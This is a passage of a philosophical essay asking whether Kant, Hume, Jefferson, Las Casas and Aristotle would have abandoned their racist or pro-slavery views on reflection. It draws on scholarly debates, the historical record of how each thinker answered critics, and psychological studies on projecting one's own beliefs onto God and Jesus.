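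Mills uses the principle of charity to attribute better reasoning to Kant, which makes his Kant more consistent but morally worse. This is an unusual use of the principle; the historians whom Melamed criticizes use it to attribute more acceptable opinions to Spinoza. Mills's argument will not persuade anyone who agrees with Schwitzgebel that even great philosophers often miss obvious consequences of their beliefs.

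Mills is right that we cannot settle the matter by pointing to the words "all human beings". Kleingeld gives the example of an 1883 Dutch supreme court case about whether Aletta Jacobs could vote. She paid enough tax to qualify under a law that gave the vote to "Netherlanders", but the court ruled that the word meant men, because the legislators would have mentioned women if they had intended to include them. Kant could use "human being" just as loosely. One student recorded him as saying that the Mandinka of West Africa could work in heat that "no human being" could endure.

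The universalist reading also has support beyond Kant's general wording. Ramsauer points out that Kant based the status of persons on the capacity for practical reason, which he considered part of being human. Kant's remarks about non-white people were insulting, but he never said that they lacked this capacity. He thought they used it badly or had little talent, which is different from lacking it.

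Suppose we idealize Kant by making him fully consistent. If he was an inconsistent universalist, he has to give something up, and it might be his ranking of races. If Mills is right, Kant has nothing to give up. We could still object that his principles are misleadingly worded, but he could fix that by replacing "human beings" with "white men", which would remove the universalism instead of the racism.

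If Kant was an inconsistent universalist, the best reason to expect him to drop his racial ranking rather than narrow his moral principle is that he thought moral principles came from reason alone, whereas the ranking depended on travellers' reports. When the two conflicted, he should have trusted the principle. But this argument depends on how abstractly we describe his commitment. If he was committed to respecting all human beings, he misapplied that commitment because of the ranking, but if he was committed to respecting the freedom of people who can govern themselves, he used the ranking to decide who those people were.

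Kant's treatment of women suggests how he might have handled such a conflict, because he recognized a similar one there. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he gave every human being an innate right to freedom, but he also classed all women as passive citizens, who could not vote. He admitted that the idea of a passive citizen "seems to contradict" the idea of a citizen, but he argued that the contradiction was only apparent and did not extend the vote to women.

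### Whether the two views conflict

In her 2023 book *Kant, Race, and Racism*, Lu-Adler argues, without appealing to sub-persons, that the two views never contradicted each other. She distinguishes three levels at which Kant discussed human beings: simply as rational beings in moral philosophy, as free but imperfect rational animals in anthropology, and as embodied creatures living in particular places in physical geography. On her reading, his claim that rational beings are ends and his claim that black people are suited to slavery are about different things.

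Kleingeld objects that if these are levels of abstraction, the concrete human being must still contain what the abstract one contains, so an African whom Kant described in a geography lecture was still a rational being. She also argues that the *Groundwork* is about embodied people, since Kant thought morality takes the form of commands for us because we have desires that pull against it, whereas a purely rational being would act well without commands. Marwah (2024), in his review *Huaping Lu-Adler, Kant, Race, and Racism*, admires the book but also doubts this part of it, because he thinks Kant's anthropology and geography address different questions rather than treating one subject at different levels of abstraction.

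These objections seem right to me as far as the logic goes.

Kant's division of subjects may still explain how he overlooked the contradiction, since he could work on both geography and ethics without comparing what he said in each.

Ramsauer has a different reason for doubting that there was an obvious contradiction. He thinks Kant sincerely regarded all human beings as ends in themselves, but that this idea of equality is too abstract to rule out much. Someone can believe that a whole people lacks talent for science or government without denying that its members are ends. Kant explicitly took this kind of position on women, whom he considered equal to men as human beings but not entitled to equal political rights.

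Ramsauer extends the point to slavery, arguing that when Kant wrote that some races serve only as slaves, he was describing what he thought they were good at, which does not strictly imply that anyone may enslave them. That may be true of the sentence, but it is a generous reading, given that Kant also told students how to obtain slaves and approvingly cited an opponent of abolition. Ramsauer accepts that nobody can treat a person as a living tool and also as an end. Kant's principle therefore has enough content to rule out slavery, even if it leaves open whether colonial government and unequal voting rights are permissible.

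If so, a consistent Kant might free the slaves and still expect Europeans to rule them. *Tutelage or assimilation?* develops a similar possibility from his lectures on education. Kant thought people become rational agents only through discipline and teaching, and believed some races were less able to discipline themselves. His universalism could therefore make white people the teachers of everyone else and postpone equality until everyone else had matured. *Tutelage or assimilation?* argues that this is more insidious than a universalism for whites only, because it does not look like racism.

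Better information might not have changed Kant's mind either. Ramsauer notes that by the mid-1780s Kant had written that one could prove from travellers' reports that Native Americans and black Africans were inferior, and from equally credible reports that they were anyone's equals. He knew the evidence was disputed and went on teaching the ranking.

### Did Kant change his mind?

Kleingeld proposed in 2007 that Kant abandoned the ranking in the 1790s. Kant never announced a change, so her argument is indirect. Until the early 1790s he had justified colonial rule by claiming that only whites could govern. From 1795 he condemned that rule and hoped that distant parts of the world would enter into peaceful relations under public laws. This hope makes little sense if only whites can govern, so Kleingeld infers that he had stopped believing it.

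Kleingeld adds some smaller pieces of evidence. Kant left the ranking out of his published *Anthropology*, although he had included it in his lectures on the subject. In 1795 he also credited Native Americans with courage, having earlier called them weak. But this last change proves little, because by her own account he had already made it in his 1793 book on religion. She lists lecture notes from 1793/94 among those that contain the ranking, so he could apparently praise a people's courage and still rank them low.

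Lu-Adler divides Kleingeld's argument into a factual claim, that the later Kant rejected slavery, the slave trade and colonialism, and an inference, that he must have become a racial egalitarian. She disputes both, starting with what Kant wrote about slavery in *The Metaphysics of Morals*. He argued that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because a contract requires two persons and a slave would no longer be one. This argument does not apply to people whom traders had kidnapped, since they had signed no contract. He mentioned that masters worked slaves to death on the sugar islands, but only to show why European labourers should not sign contracts without limits. Elsewhere in the book he listed black slaves among the goods traded on the coast of Guinea, without comment.

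Lu-Adler also finds very similar arguments about slavery in notes from Kant's lectures on natural right in 1784, when he certainly ranked the races. If he could make these arguments while holding that view, his repeating them in 1797 is not evidence that he had changed his mind about race.

On the inference, Lu-Adler argues that people can oppose slavery and empire without believing in racial equality. She suggests that Kant judged slavery mainly by its role in history. In the 1780s he could tolerate it as part of Europe's progress, which he expected to lead eventually to a better world. By the mid-1790s France was at war with much of Europe, and the colonial powers were fighting over the Caribbean. Slavery and the slave trade now threatened the peace on which progress depended, so Kant could turn against them without thinking any better of the slaves. Notes from a 1792 lecture, which Lu-Adler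 mentions in passing, support the logical point. Kant reportedly called the slave trade morally objectionable in the same year that he described black people as created for plantation work.

She also notes that Kant did not withdraw his earlier writings on race. Publishers reprinted his essays on the subject between 1793 and 1799, and the 1799 reprint of the 1788 essay kept its insults word for word. In the *Anthropology*, Kant referred readers interested in the character of the races to a 1796 book by Christoph Girtanner, which contains similar claims. The referral seems to be stronger evidence than the reprints, because Kant wrote it himself in 1798. But Kleingeld points out that Kant also said in the *Anthropology* that racial differences were irrelevant to his subject, which was what human beings can make of themselves.

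In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld focuses on Kant's reasons for opposing colonialism. Lu-Adler had relied on a sentence in which Kant wrote that "the worst of this" was that European states did not even profit from their violence, and that the sugar islands served only to train sailors for wars in Europe. Kleingeld answers that the sentence follows a long condemnation of what Europeans had done to the inhabitants. Opponents of slavery also often added practical arguments to persuade readers who were unmoved by moral ones.

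Lu-Adler and Kleingeld disagree about the grammar of a sentence in one of Kant's drafts. Kant wrote that the slave trade wronged black peoples, and did so even more "for Europe" through its consequences. Lu-Adler takes him to mean that the consequences were bad for Europe. Kleingeld takes him to mean that they increased Europe's guilt, since he went on to describe Europeans burying masses of people at the bottom of the sea and letting entire peoples starve.

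Kleingeld responds to Kant's silence about the ranking by arguing that he hardly ever announced his changes of mind. Scholars don't demand a retraction before accepting that he revised other doctrines, and she sees no reason to demand one here. She grants that someone could consistently oppose colonialism and still rank the races. But she argues that because Kant had used the ranking to defend colonialism, his rejection of colonialism is evidence that he had also rejected the ranking.

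Kleingeld has the better case on colonialism, because Kant's complaints about treachery, famine and oppression are hard to read as concern for Europe alone. Her case about his ranking of the races is less secure. The evidence suggests that by 1795 he no longer considered non-white peoples unfit to govern themselves, or at least no longer thought this entitled Europeans to govern them. He could have held either view and still considered them less gifted in science and philosophy.

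Gani (2025), in *Kant as Methodology*, finds no serious discussion of the Haitian Revolution in Kant's work. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and eventually founded Haiti. Kant took a great interest in the French Revolution, so if he had come to abhor slavery, one might expect him to have welcomed a revolution that ended it. His silence may have other explanations, such as his view that there is no right to rebel, but it fits poorly with the idea that he had undergone a deep moral transformation.

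### Real and hypothetical changes of mind

If Kleingeld is right, Kant rejected the ranking of races in his last years, and saying so requires no extrapolation. But he had not yet rejected it when he wrote the *Groundwork*. A reader who interprets the *Groundwork* as the work of a racial egalitarian because Kant later became one attributes to him at sixty-one an opinion he reached at about seventy.

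We would also learn more about Kant from a real change of mind than from a hypothetical one. Someone extrapolating Kant's views chooses the new conditions and decides which of his beliefs would give way. If Kant really changed his mind, his own commitments determined the result, under conditions that nobody had chosen to produce it.

If Kant had died early in 1793, an admirer might have claimed that with a few more years of thought he would have dropped his ranking of races, because it contradicted his principles. On Kleingeld's account, this prediction would have been correct. But the admirer could have argued in the same way that Kant would come to support political rights for women, and he never did, though he lived until 1804. We can rarely check an argument from consistency, and in this case it would have produced one correct prediction out of two.

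We would also need to know why Kant changed his view. If Kleingeld is right that he came to see colonialism as a violation of people's rights, his moral principles probably contributed. If Lu-Adler is right that he was worried about war, the change was a response to political events and is little evidence of where respect for persons would have led him. Either way, he was drawing on his experience of the 1790s as well as what he already knew, and he might have kept the ranking if he had thought for longer in a quieter decade.

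If Kant never changed his mind about race, that is evidence that further reflection would not have changed it either. He held his universal principle for years during the abolition debate, while critics such as Georg Forster challenged him about race. Anyone who claims that more reflection would have led him to a different view has to explain why those years did not change his mind.

### Mills's revised Kantianism

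Mills said he was agnostic about whether Kant had changed his mind, and his theory did not depend on the answer. In *Black Radical Kantianism* (2018, reprinted in *SGIR Review* in 2019), he proposed a theory that uses Kant's ideas against racial domination. He often put the word "Kantianism" in quotation marks to show that the theory was his own revision.

Mills thought that merely deleting the racist passages and applying Kant's principles to everyone would conceal the difference race has made to people's lives. His revision therefore keeps race at the centre of the theory but changes its meaning. Kant treated race as a place in a natural hierarchy of superior and inferior people, whereas Mills treats it as a place in a social hierarchy in which some people have dominated others who are in fact their equals. The revised theory must then explain what respect for persons requires in a society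 that has long denied it to some of its members, including how to correct the injustices that remain.

Mills had a model for this in feminist philosophy. Carol Hay argues that Kant's duty to respect oneself as a person requires women to resist everyday sexism, a conclusion Kant did not draw.

Mills started from Kant for several reasons. Kant's ideas now dominate much of Western moral and political theory, so a theorist who uses them can join the main debate. Mills also found the ideas attractive once the racism was removed, especially respect for individual rights and the hope of a world of equals. Finally, he thought that black political thought already contained something like a Kantian demand, because it had developed largely in opposition to a white domination that denied black people equal personhood.

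Huseyinzadegan (2022), in *Charles Mills' 'Black Radical Kantianism' as a Plot Twist for Kant Studies*, emphasizes Mills's insistence that people who adapt Kant for modern purposes first admit that he was a racist and that his racism was part of his philosophy. Most of them start by setting his racism aside, but Mills held that they can see what needs changing only after admitting this. Huseyinzadegan admires this method but doubts that Kantian liberalism is the best tool against white supremacy.

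Kleingeld sees a difficulty in how Mills combined interpreting Kant with building an anti-racist theory. As an interpreter, Mills wanted to translate Kant's principles into principles for white men. But nobody could build such a theory from that version, so as a theorist he had to return to Kant's general wording. This is a problem only if the revised theory is supposed to recover what Kant meant. Mills could give Kant's sentences a scope that he believed Kant had not intended, and take responsibility for the change.

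He would still have to defend the new theory on its merits. Ramsauer asks how anyone gets from abstract equality to specific political ideals without just confirming what they already believe, and thinks Mills left this partly unanswered. Someone who openly revises Kant's theory can't answer by appealing to what Kant would have said. They need arguments about what justice requires, and the quality of those arguments doesn't depend on whether Kant would have accepted them.

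## What past thinkers did when they met objections

Several of the thinkers whose views on race or slavery we now condemn lived long enough to hear those views criticized. Their responses are the closest we have to a test of what they would have thought "on reflection". Their critics chose the new arguments and evidence, so no modern admirer could select the ones most likely to persuade them. The conditions were not ideal, since people often read their critics while busy or offended. But unlike an argument from consistency, a real response can show which belief, if any, a person gave up when someone pointed out a problem.

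### Hume's footnote

In his essay "Of National Characters" (1748), David Hume argued that nations differ because of factors such as government and poverty rather than climate. In a footnote added for the 1753–54 edition, he wrote that he suspected that black people, "and in general all the other species of men", were naturally inferior to whites. He claimed that only white people had ever produced civilized nations or eminent individuals. He had heard of a learned black man in Jamaica, but compared him to a parrot that speaks a few words.

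James Beattie, a professor at Aberdeen, attacked this footnote in his *Essay on Truth* (1770), in a passage reprinted in Eze's anthology *Race and the Enlightenment* (1997). He argued first that even if Africans had no arts or sciences, Hume would still have to show that they could never acquire them, since the people of Britain and France had been just as "savage" two thousand years earlier. He added that nobody could know Hume's claims were true without having met every black person who ever lived. He also thought the claims were false, because Peru and Mexico had been impressive empires. Finally, he thought it was no more reasonable to expect a slave in Europe to become famous for genius than to expect an ordinary European to become a king.

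Hume corrected his essays for the last time shortly before he died in 1776, and the new edition appeared in 1777. *Hume's Cultural Bigotry* (Qu 2025) gives the final wording of the footnote. Hume now suspected only black people of natural inferiority, and wrote that there had "scarcely ever" been a civilized nation of their complexion. He kept almost everything else, including his comparison of a Jamaican man known for his learning to a parrot.

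Hume had therefore withdrawn his insult to most of the world's peoples, but he still applied it to Black people. The change also weakened his argument. He still inferred from the "uniform and constant difference" between the races that nature had made them different, although his revised wording, "scarcely ever", implies that the difference was not uniform.

Scholars disagree about whether Beattie caused the revision. John Immerwahr thought he probably did, but Garrett (2000), in *Hume's Revised Racism Revisited*, considers this thesis seriously flawed and notes that it is unclear how much of Beattie's book Hume read. The revision does fit Beattie's objections, because Peru and Mexico are not counterexamples to a claim only about black people. But Hume could have narrowed the claim for other reasons, such as that the original was hard to reconcile with his own remarks about the learning of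 China.

Careless quotation can hide Hume's revision of his footnote. According to the editor of Hume's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, the nineteenth-century editors Green and Grose mistakenly printed the original footnote as the final one, which makes it look as if Hume changed nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Beattie* makes the opposite mistake by quoting the 1777 wording as the text that Beattie condemned in 1770.

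Hume knew about Beattie. He had a policy of not answering critics, but in a letter to his publisher he called Beattie "a bigoted silly fellow". Eze (2000), in *Hume, Race, and Human Nature*, argues that the footnote must have mattered to Hume, since he kept it through so many revisions. Hume was willing to delete things he no longer wanted to say. Until 1768, for example, his essay on the liberty of the press contained a passage claiming that this liberty "may be claimed as the common right of mankind", and he cut the passage from the next edition.

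An admirer could have made a good case that Hume would delete the footnote too. Bailey (2024) argues in *Hume on Race and Slavery* that Hume's account of human nature mainly emphasizes how similar people are psychologically. Qu shows that the footnote also breaks Hume's own rules of reasoning. In the main text, Hume explained national differences by social causes and said that sensible people allow for exceptions to generalizations about nations. In the footnote, he added an unnecessary second kind of cause and dismissed the man in Jamaica without evidence. A perfectly consistent Hume might well have dropped the footnote, but when Hume reread it after Beattie's attack, he narrowed it instead. Perhaps he would have listened more carefully to a critic he respected, but we have no record of such a critic challenging the footnote.

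### Kant's two critics

Kant had in 1764 repeated Hume's claims about black people, and he too had some contact with Beattie's book. Wolff (2019), a Kant scholar, recalls on his blog that he once showed how important the book was in acquainting Kant with Hume's doubts about cause and effect. Those doubts led Kant to the central ideas of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Wolff noticed only much later that the same book opposed the slave trade.

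We do not know whether Kant read Beattie's pages on race. If he did, they had no visible effect, although an objection to his views about causation changed the course of his philosophy. So we should be careful about inferring that a thinker would have given up a prejudice because he was generally open to argument or evidence. Saint-Andre's confidence that Aristotle would have corrected his own errors depends on this kind of inference.

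Georg Forster's criticism certainly reached Kant. Forster, a naturalist who had sailed around the world with Captain Cook, criticized Kant's theory of race in a 1786 article in the journal *Der Teutsche Merkur*. He complained that Kant had defined race first and then fitted the observations to the definition. He also doubted that Kant could know that all humans had common ancestors, and thought that black and white people might have separate origins. Forster answered those who feared that this idea would encourage cruelty by asking whether the belief that black people are our brothers had ever made a slave driver lower his whip.

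Kant answered Forster in the same journal in early 1788, in *On the Use of Teleological Principles in Philosophy*. He argued that observers need a principle to tell them what to look for, and he defended common ancestry and his definition of race. He did not answer the question about the whip. In the same essay, he claimed that black people lacked an inner drive to activity, a harsher view than the one he had published in the 1770s. We cannot tell whether Forster's criticism contributed to the change.

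Forster's view was only partly the modern one, since Kant was right about common ancestry and Forster was wrong. If Kant had accepted all of Forster's objections, he would have had to accept that Africans might be a separate stock, an idea that later defenders of slavery found very useful. People who imagine a past thinker reflecting on his views usually suppose that he meets today's best arguments, but his actual critics often mixed good objections with bad ones.

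Kant may have changed his mind about race in the 1790s, but if he did, nothing suggests that Forster persuaded him.

### Jefferson and the almanac

Thomas Jefferson, the main author of the American Declaration of Independence, was more tentative than Hume or Kant. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) he described a plan to free slaves gradually and settle them elsewhere. He also proposed, "as a suspicion only", that black people were inferior to whites in body and mind. He thought one could scarcely find a black person able to follow Euclid's geometry, and he left his suspicion to be tested by further observation, so his readers knew what kind of evidence would count against him.

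Benjamin Banneker, a free black man from Maryland who had taught himself astronomy, calculated an almanac and sent the manuscript to Thomas Jefferson in August 1791. In the accompanying *Letter from Benjamin Banneker to Thomas Jefferson* (1791), he quoted the Declaration of Independence's words about equality back to its author. He accused Jefferson of holding people in slavery by fraud and violence, a crime Jefferson had condemned when Britain was the oppressor, and asked him, in words from the Book of Job, to "put your Souls in their Souls stead". Banneker gave Jefferson new information, pointed out an inconsistency and asked him to imagine a slave's life, which covers much of what philosophers have meant by better conditions for judgment.

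Jefferson replied eleven days later. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Benjamin Banneker* (1791) he thanked Banneker warmly and wrote that nobody wished more than he did to see proof that black people had equal talents. He ignored the remarks about the Declaration and his own slaves. On the same day he sent the almanac to the French mathematician Condorcet. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Nicolas de Condorcet* (1791) he called Banneker "a very respectable Mathematician" and said he had seen "very elegant solutions of Geometrical problems by him". This was close to the evidence he had said he could not find, but he now wanted to see more such cases before he would consider the matter proved.

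Jefferson could reasonably say that one mathematician did not settle a question about a whole population, but his response to further cases is more revealing. In 1808 Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who opposed slavery, sent him a book about the literature of black writers. Jefferson replied politely in the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Gregoire* (1809) that he had based his doubts on what he had seen in Virginia, where slaves had little chance to develop their abilities, and that he hoped to see them completely refuted.

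That October he described the same exchange to his friend Joel Barlow, a poet and diplomat who had also been arguing with Grégoire. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow* (1809) he said that Grégoire had credulously collected every story he could find, and that all of them together were weaker evidence than what was known about Banneker. He belittled that evidence too. Banneker knew enough trigonometry to make almanacs, but Jefferson suspected that a white neighbour had helped him, and he judged from Banneker's long letter that he had "a mind of very common stature indeed". He told Barlow he had given Grégoire "a very soft answer".

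Jefferson did not mention any discovery since 1791 that would explain his lower opinion of Banneker. He had treated other black writers similarly in the *Notes*, where he suggested that someone might have improved the letters of Ignatius Sancho, a black writer in London. Over a quarter of a century he kept saying that he had only expressed a doubt and was waiting for evidence, but he found a reason to discount most of the evidence that arrived. He told Barlow that St Domingo, now Haiti, would in time throw light on the question.

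Without the letter to Barlow, we might easily have concluded that Jefferson was changing his mind. A Philadelphia printer published his exchange with Banneker as a pamphlet in 1792 (National Park Service, *The Letters of Benjamin Banneker and Thomas Jefferson*), so readers at the time could have got that impression. A private letter isn't necessarily more sincere than a polite one, and Jefferson may have exaggerated to please a friend who was annoyed with Grégoire. But the difference between the two letters makes his courteous replies to critics poor evidence of what he believed.

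Jefferson's position on the moral question was better. He wrote to Grégoire about black people that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights", since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him the master of anyone else. Jefferson rejected the idea that greater intelligence entitles anyone to rule, but kept his doubts about black people's intelligence. This is roughly the reverse of what Aristotle could have done, which was to give up his factual premises about slaves and keep his moral one. It was not clearly a change of mind, because Jefferson had already called for emancipation in the *Notes*. Although he accepted the principle, he remained a slaveholder all his life.

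### Las Casas regrets his advice

The Spanish priest Bartolomé de las Casas later condemned something he had once recommended. He arrived in the Caribbean in 1502 and for some years lived off the forced labour of native people. In 1514, while preparing a sermon, he was struck by a biblical passage against offering God what one has taken from the poor. He gave up the forced labourers he held and spent the rest of his life defending the native peoples of the Americas.

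To save the Indians, Las Casas suggested to the Crown in 1516 that black and other slaves could replace them in the mines. He made similar requests for years afterwards, including in 1531. Spaniards were already shipping enslaved Africans to the Caribbean, and he encouraged the trade.

Las Casas severely judged his earlier advice to bring enslaved Africans to the Indies in his *History of the Indies*, which he was still writing around 1560. He wrote that when he gave the advice, he had not noticed how unjustly the Portuguese captured and enslaved Africans. Had he understood this, he would not have given it for anything in the world, because the same reasoning applied to Africans as to Indians. He was not sure that his ignorance and good intentions would excuse him before God.

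Experience alone does not seem to have changed his mind, since he had seen enslaved Africans in the Caribbean for decades and kept asking for more. We also know of no one who argued him out of his position. The argument he eventually gave was one he had used on behalf of the Indians since the 1510s.

Testimony most likely changed Las Casas's mind about African slavery. His *History* includes a long account of Portuguese raids on the African coast, drawn from Portuguese chronicles. He had passed through Lisbon in 1547, and João de Barros published the first part of his chronicle in 1552, so Las Casas probably learned the details around that time. These details undermined the usual excuse for buying African slaves, that they had been captured in just wars. He already believed that enslaving people captured unjustly was wrong, so he could apply this belief to Africans once he accepted the facts.

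Las Casas learned something new and applied a principle he already held, much as in the example of showing Aristotle the sunspots. But we depend on his own account, and an old man worried about divine judgment had a motive to remember himself as ignorant rather than indifferent. His change of mind was also limited, because he condemned how Africans had been enslaved, and that does not require rejecting slavery in every case. And he took more than thirty years to apply to Africans an argument he was using about Indians almost every day.

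### Aristotle at Valladolid

By then Las Casas had taken part in a dispute about how to apply Aristotle. In 1550 the emperor Charles V summoned a panel of theologians and jurists to Valladolid to consider whether Spain could justly conquer the Indians before converting them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had translated the *Politics* into Latin, argued that it could. Las Casas disagreed and read his reply aloud over several days. The panel met again in 1551.

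Sepúlveda, who had never been to the Americas, argued that the Indians were barbarians and natural slaves, and that wiser people should rule them for the Indians' own benefit. He said they were to the Spanish as children are to adults and women to men, which resembles Aristotle's list of natural rulers and subjects. He also cited human sacrifice and the needs of missionaries.

Las Casas answered by distinguishing several senses of "barbarian". People may be called barbarians because they act cruelly, as Spaniards often did, because they have no written language, or because they are not Christians. The word can also mean wild people without laws or government, and he took Aristotle's remarks on natural slavery to be about only this last group. The Indians had cities, laws and skilled crafts, so they did not belong to it. He added that such wild people must be very rare, since nature usually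 achieves what it aims at.

That last argument is very Aristotelian, but it goes against Aristotle's own conclusion. Aristotle's trust in nature gave him a reason to expect natural slaves to exist, while Las Casas used a similar belief to argue that hardly any did.

Las Casas and Sepúlveda both knew Aristotle well, and in 1550 each could have cited real passages to support his view of what Aristotle would say about the Indians. Aristotle's categories did not settle the question, because the answer also depended on what the Indians were like and which of Aristotle's ideas mattered most. Evidence did not bring the two men to agree either. Las Casas had spent much of his life in the Americas, but Sepúlveda did not accept his testimony and kept attacking him in writing. The panel left no joint verdict, and both men claimed to have won.

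Las Casas relied on Aristotle for some of his arguments, but not for his view that Christians should treat even true barbarians gently and try to win them over. For that, he set Aristotle aside and appealed to Christ's command to love one's neighbour, without claiming that Aristotle would have agreed.

### Alcidamas and the view Aristotle rejected

Aristotle encountered criticism of slavery in his own lifetime. Alcidamas, an orator of the generation before him, wrote a speech about the Messenians, a Greek people whom the Spartans had held in serfdom for centuries until a Theban army freed them around 370 BC. An ancient commentator quotes a sentence from the speech in which Alcidamas says that god left everyone free and that nature has made nobody a slave. Aristotle knew the speech, because he mentions it in the *Rhetoric* (I.13, 1373b18) as an example of an appeal to natural justice.

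Other Greeks expressed similar ideas. A character in Euripides' *Ion* says that only the name brings shame to a slave, and that a good slave is otherwise no worse than a free man. The comic poet Philemon, a younger contemporary of Aristotle, wrote that a slave has the same flesh as anyone else and that chance, not nature, enslaves the body. The sophist Antiphon held that Greeks and foreigners are alike by nature, although he does not discuss slavery in the surviving fragment.

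These remarks are limited evidence of opposition to slavery itself. Alcidamas was defending one group of Greeks against Sparta, and speakers often use a principle broader than their case requires. Nothing shows that he wanted to free the slaves of Athens. Euripides and Philemon gave their lines to characters in plays. But Aristotle clearly knew the opinion that nobody is a slave by nature, because he discussed it in the *Politics* before rejecting it.

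People often cite Alcidamas to show that Aristotle could have known better, which bears on whether to blame him. For attribution, Alcidamas counts against the idea that Aristotle would have rejected slavery if someone had suggested it, because Alcidamas already had. Anyone extrapolating Aristotle's views would have to say what he had still not heard. It might be a better argument, since Alcidamas's surviving sentence gives no reasons, or evidence about what slaves could do. Either could have changed Aristotle's mind, but the existence of a rival opinion does not show that it would have.

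Someone can also fully understand an opinion and find it unconvincing because of their other beliefs. Aristotle thought that some people could not deliberate and that a good life needed other people's labour. To him, Alcidamas's claim may have looked like fine rhetoric that ignored obvious facts. Beattie suggested that it would have been worthier of Aristotle to infer a universal right to liberty from the universal desire for it. Beattie was criticizing Aristotle and did not present this as a prediction of what he would have thought.

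### A small and selected record

Hume, Kant, Jefferson and Las Casas are too few to show how often people give up such views when challenged. They are also an unrepresentative sample, because we know about their views through their fame and through embarrassing texts that later readers wanted to explain. Someone whose friend talked him out of a similar opinion before he published it would have left no such text. Las Casas may be no more typical than the others, since he is well known partly for changing his mind so publicly.

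Most of these encounters were also short. Forster answered Kant in one article, and Banneker sent Jefferson one letter and an almanac. None of the three who resisted is known to have spent years in serious discussion with educated black people, which might have affected them more than anything they read. Their resistance is therefore better evidence of how they would have responded to a few more arguments than of how a very different life would have changed their views. Jefferson is a partial exception, because he returned to the question for almost twenty-five years.

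Money and politics may also have mattered. The Library of Congress page *Jefferson Responds to Banneker* describes Jefferson as one of Virginia's largest planters and slaveholders. He had much to lose by taking Banneker's argument seriously, and he was a politician whose letters could end up in print. Las Casas had given up the Indians he held long before he condemned the enslavement of Africans, so admitting he had been wrong hurt his pride more than it reduced his income.

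A defender of Jefferson could reply that financial interest prevents people from reflecting properly, and that we should ask what he would have thought without it. This is a legitimate idealization, but it requires evidence that his financial interest was what sustained his doubts. Kant owned no slaves or plantation, yet he defended his ranking of the races against Forster.

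## Psychological experiments on projecting one's own views

When the texts do not settle what Aristotle or Kant would have thought on reflection, readers have to estimate it, and they may attribute their own opinions to the philosopher. Psychologists call this projection. The studies most relevant to past thinkers asked people about God, Jesus and imaginary strangers. The results may apply only partly to Aristotle and Kant, because both left long written arguments on the questions at issue.

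### God, Bill Gates and the average American

The suspicion that people model their gods on themselves is very old. *The faces of God in America* (2018), a study of how American Christians picture God, quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who said that horses and cattle would draw gods that looked like themselves.

Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) tested this suspicion in seven studies, reported in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*. The first four surveyed groups including Boston rail commuters, University of Chicago students and a nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants gave their own opinion on an issue, then estimated God's opinion and those of other people, who included Bill Gates, President George W. Bush and the average American (UChicago News, *Study*). On important social and ethical issues, participants' own opinions correlated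 more strongly with those they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other people.

This correlation might exist only because believers had taken their opinions from what their religion taught them about God. To test this, Epley and colleagues used the next two studies to change participants' opinions and check whether their estimates of God's opinions changed too. In one study, participants wrote a speech for or against the death penalty and delivered it to a video camera, an exercise known to affect the beliefs people report. Their estimates of God's opinion shifted with their own opinions, while their estimates of other people's opinions did so less consistently. Making the speech had taught them nothing about God, so the new estimates must have come from the change in their own opinions.

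In the last study, brain scans showed that thinking about God's beliefs activated many of the same regions as thinking about one's own beliefs. Thinking about another person's beliefs activated those regions less. This adds little to the speech experiment, since similar brain activity could accompany several kinds of reasoning. Epley and colleagues concluded that, unlike a compass, beliefs about God's opinions may "point people further in whatever direction they are already facing". They allowed that such beliefs could still guide people who have not made up their minds.

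Projecting one's opinions onto God is not necessarily a mistake, however. *Vox Dei*, a blog post about the research, discusses an alternative explanation from David Killoren. Suppose a believer thinks that the death penalty is wrong and that God knows every moral truth. She has to conclude that God thinks so too, and if she changes her mind, she should change her estimate of God's opinion as well. She has no reason to do the same for Bill Gates, who can be wrong. Consistent believers could therefore produce much the same results.

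A reader can make the same inference about an Aristotle who knows every moral truth, but they could make it about anyone idealized that far, even Caligula. If Aristotle has only learned more about slaves, the reader needs evidence about him to estimate his opinion, as they would for Bill Gates.

### Jesus on taxes and marriage

Jesus is more like a past thinker than God is, because people know his views from ancient texts and often ask what he would say about modern questions. For *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012) surveyed 1,256 people from an online panel. The 787 Christians among them rated their own political views on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative), then rated the views Jesus would hold if he were alive today.

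Ross and colleagues removed 112 respondents who rated Fox News as more liberal than CNN, because these people had probably misread the questions or answered them perversely. They also left out anyone at the midpoint of the scale, then compared 213 liberals with 261 conservatives.

| Average rating | Liberals | Conservatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own views | 20.75 | 77.09 | 56.34 |
| Jesus's views | 26.98 | 72.82 | 45.84 |

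The two groups differed almost as much in the views they attributed to Jesus as in their own views. The correlation between a person's own position and the one they attributed to Jesus was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. It was higher among people who called their Christianity very central to their identity (0.76) than among the rest (0.55), so stronger religious attachment did not make people's estimates of Jesus's views more independent of their own.

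Jesus cannot be at both 27 and 73 on the scale. If there is a fact about where he would stand, at least one group's average must be wrong by about 23 points or more. The survey cannot show which group that is, and the other group's average might be exactly right, even if it is biased.

A biased estimate of what a thinker would have concluded may be no evidence about the thinker. Suppose a reader says that Kant would have given up his ranking of races after more thought. Her saying so is evidence about Kant only if she would be more likely to say it if it were true than if it were false. If she would be equally likely to say it either way, her opinion should not change anyone else's. Any arguments she gives should be judged separately, because other people can check them against Kant's texts.

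Ross and colleagues also asked about four specific issues. Taxing the rich to help the poor and making it easier for illegal immigrants to gain citizenship and social services were what they called fellowship issues. The other two, abortion and same-sex marriage, concerned personal morality. Again, people's own views correlated with the views they attributed to Jesus, from 0.57 on immigration to 0.75 on same-sex marriage.

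But the participants gave Jesus different views from their own. Liberals and conservatives both placed him to their left on taxes and immigration and to their right on abortion and marriage. Ross and colleagues had expected some of this, because believers idealize Jesus and admit that they fall short of him. The pattern would also make sense if people started from their own opinion, moved it in the direction the Gospels or their church suggested, and stopped too soon. Someone who says that a reflective Aristotle would be "a little less egalitarian than we are" might likewise have started from their own view and adjusted it too little, so the difference doesn't show that they started from Aristotle's.

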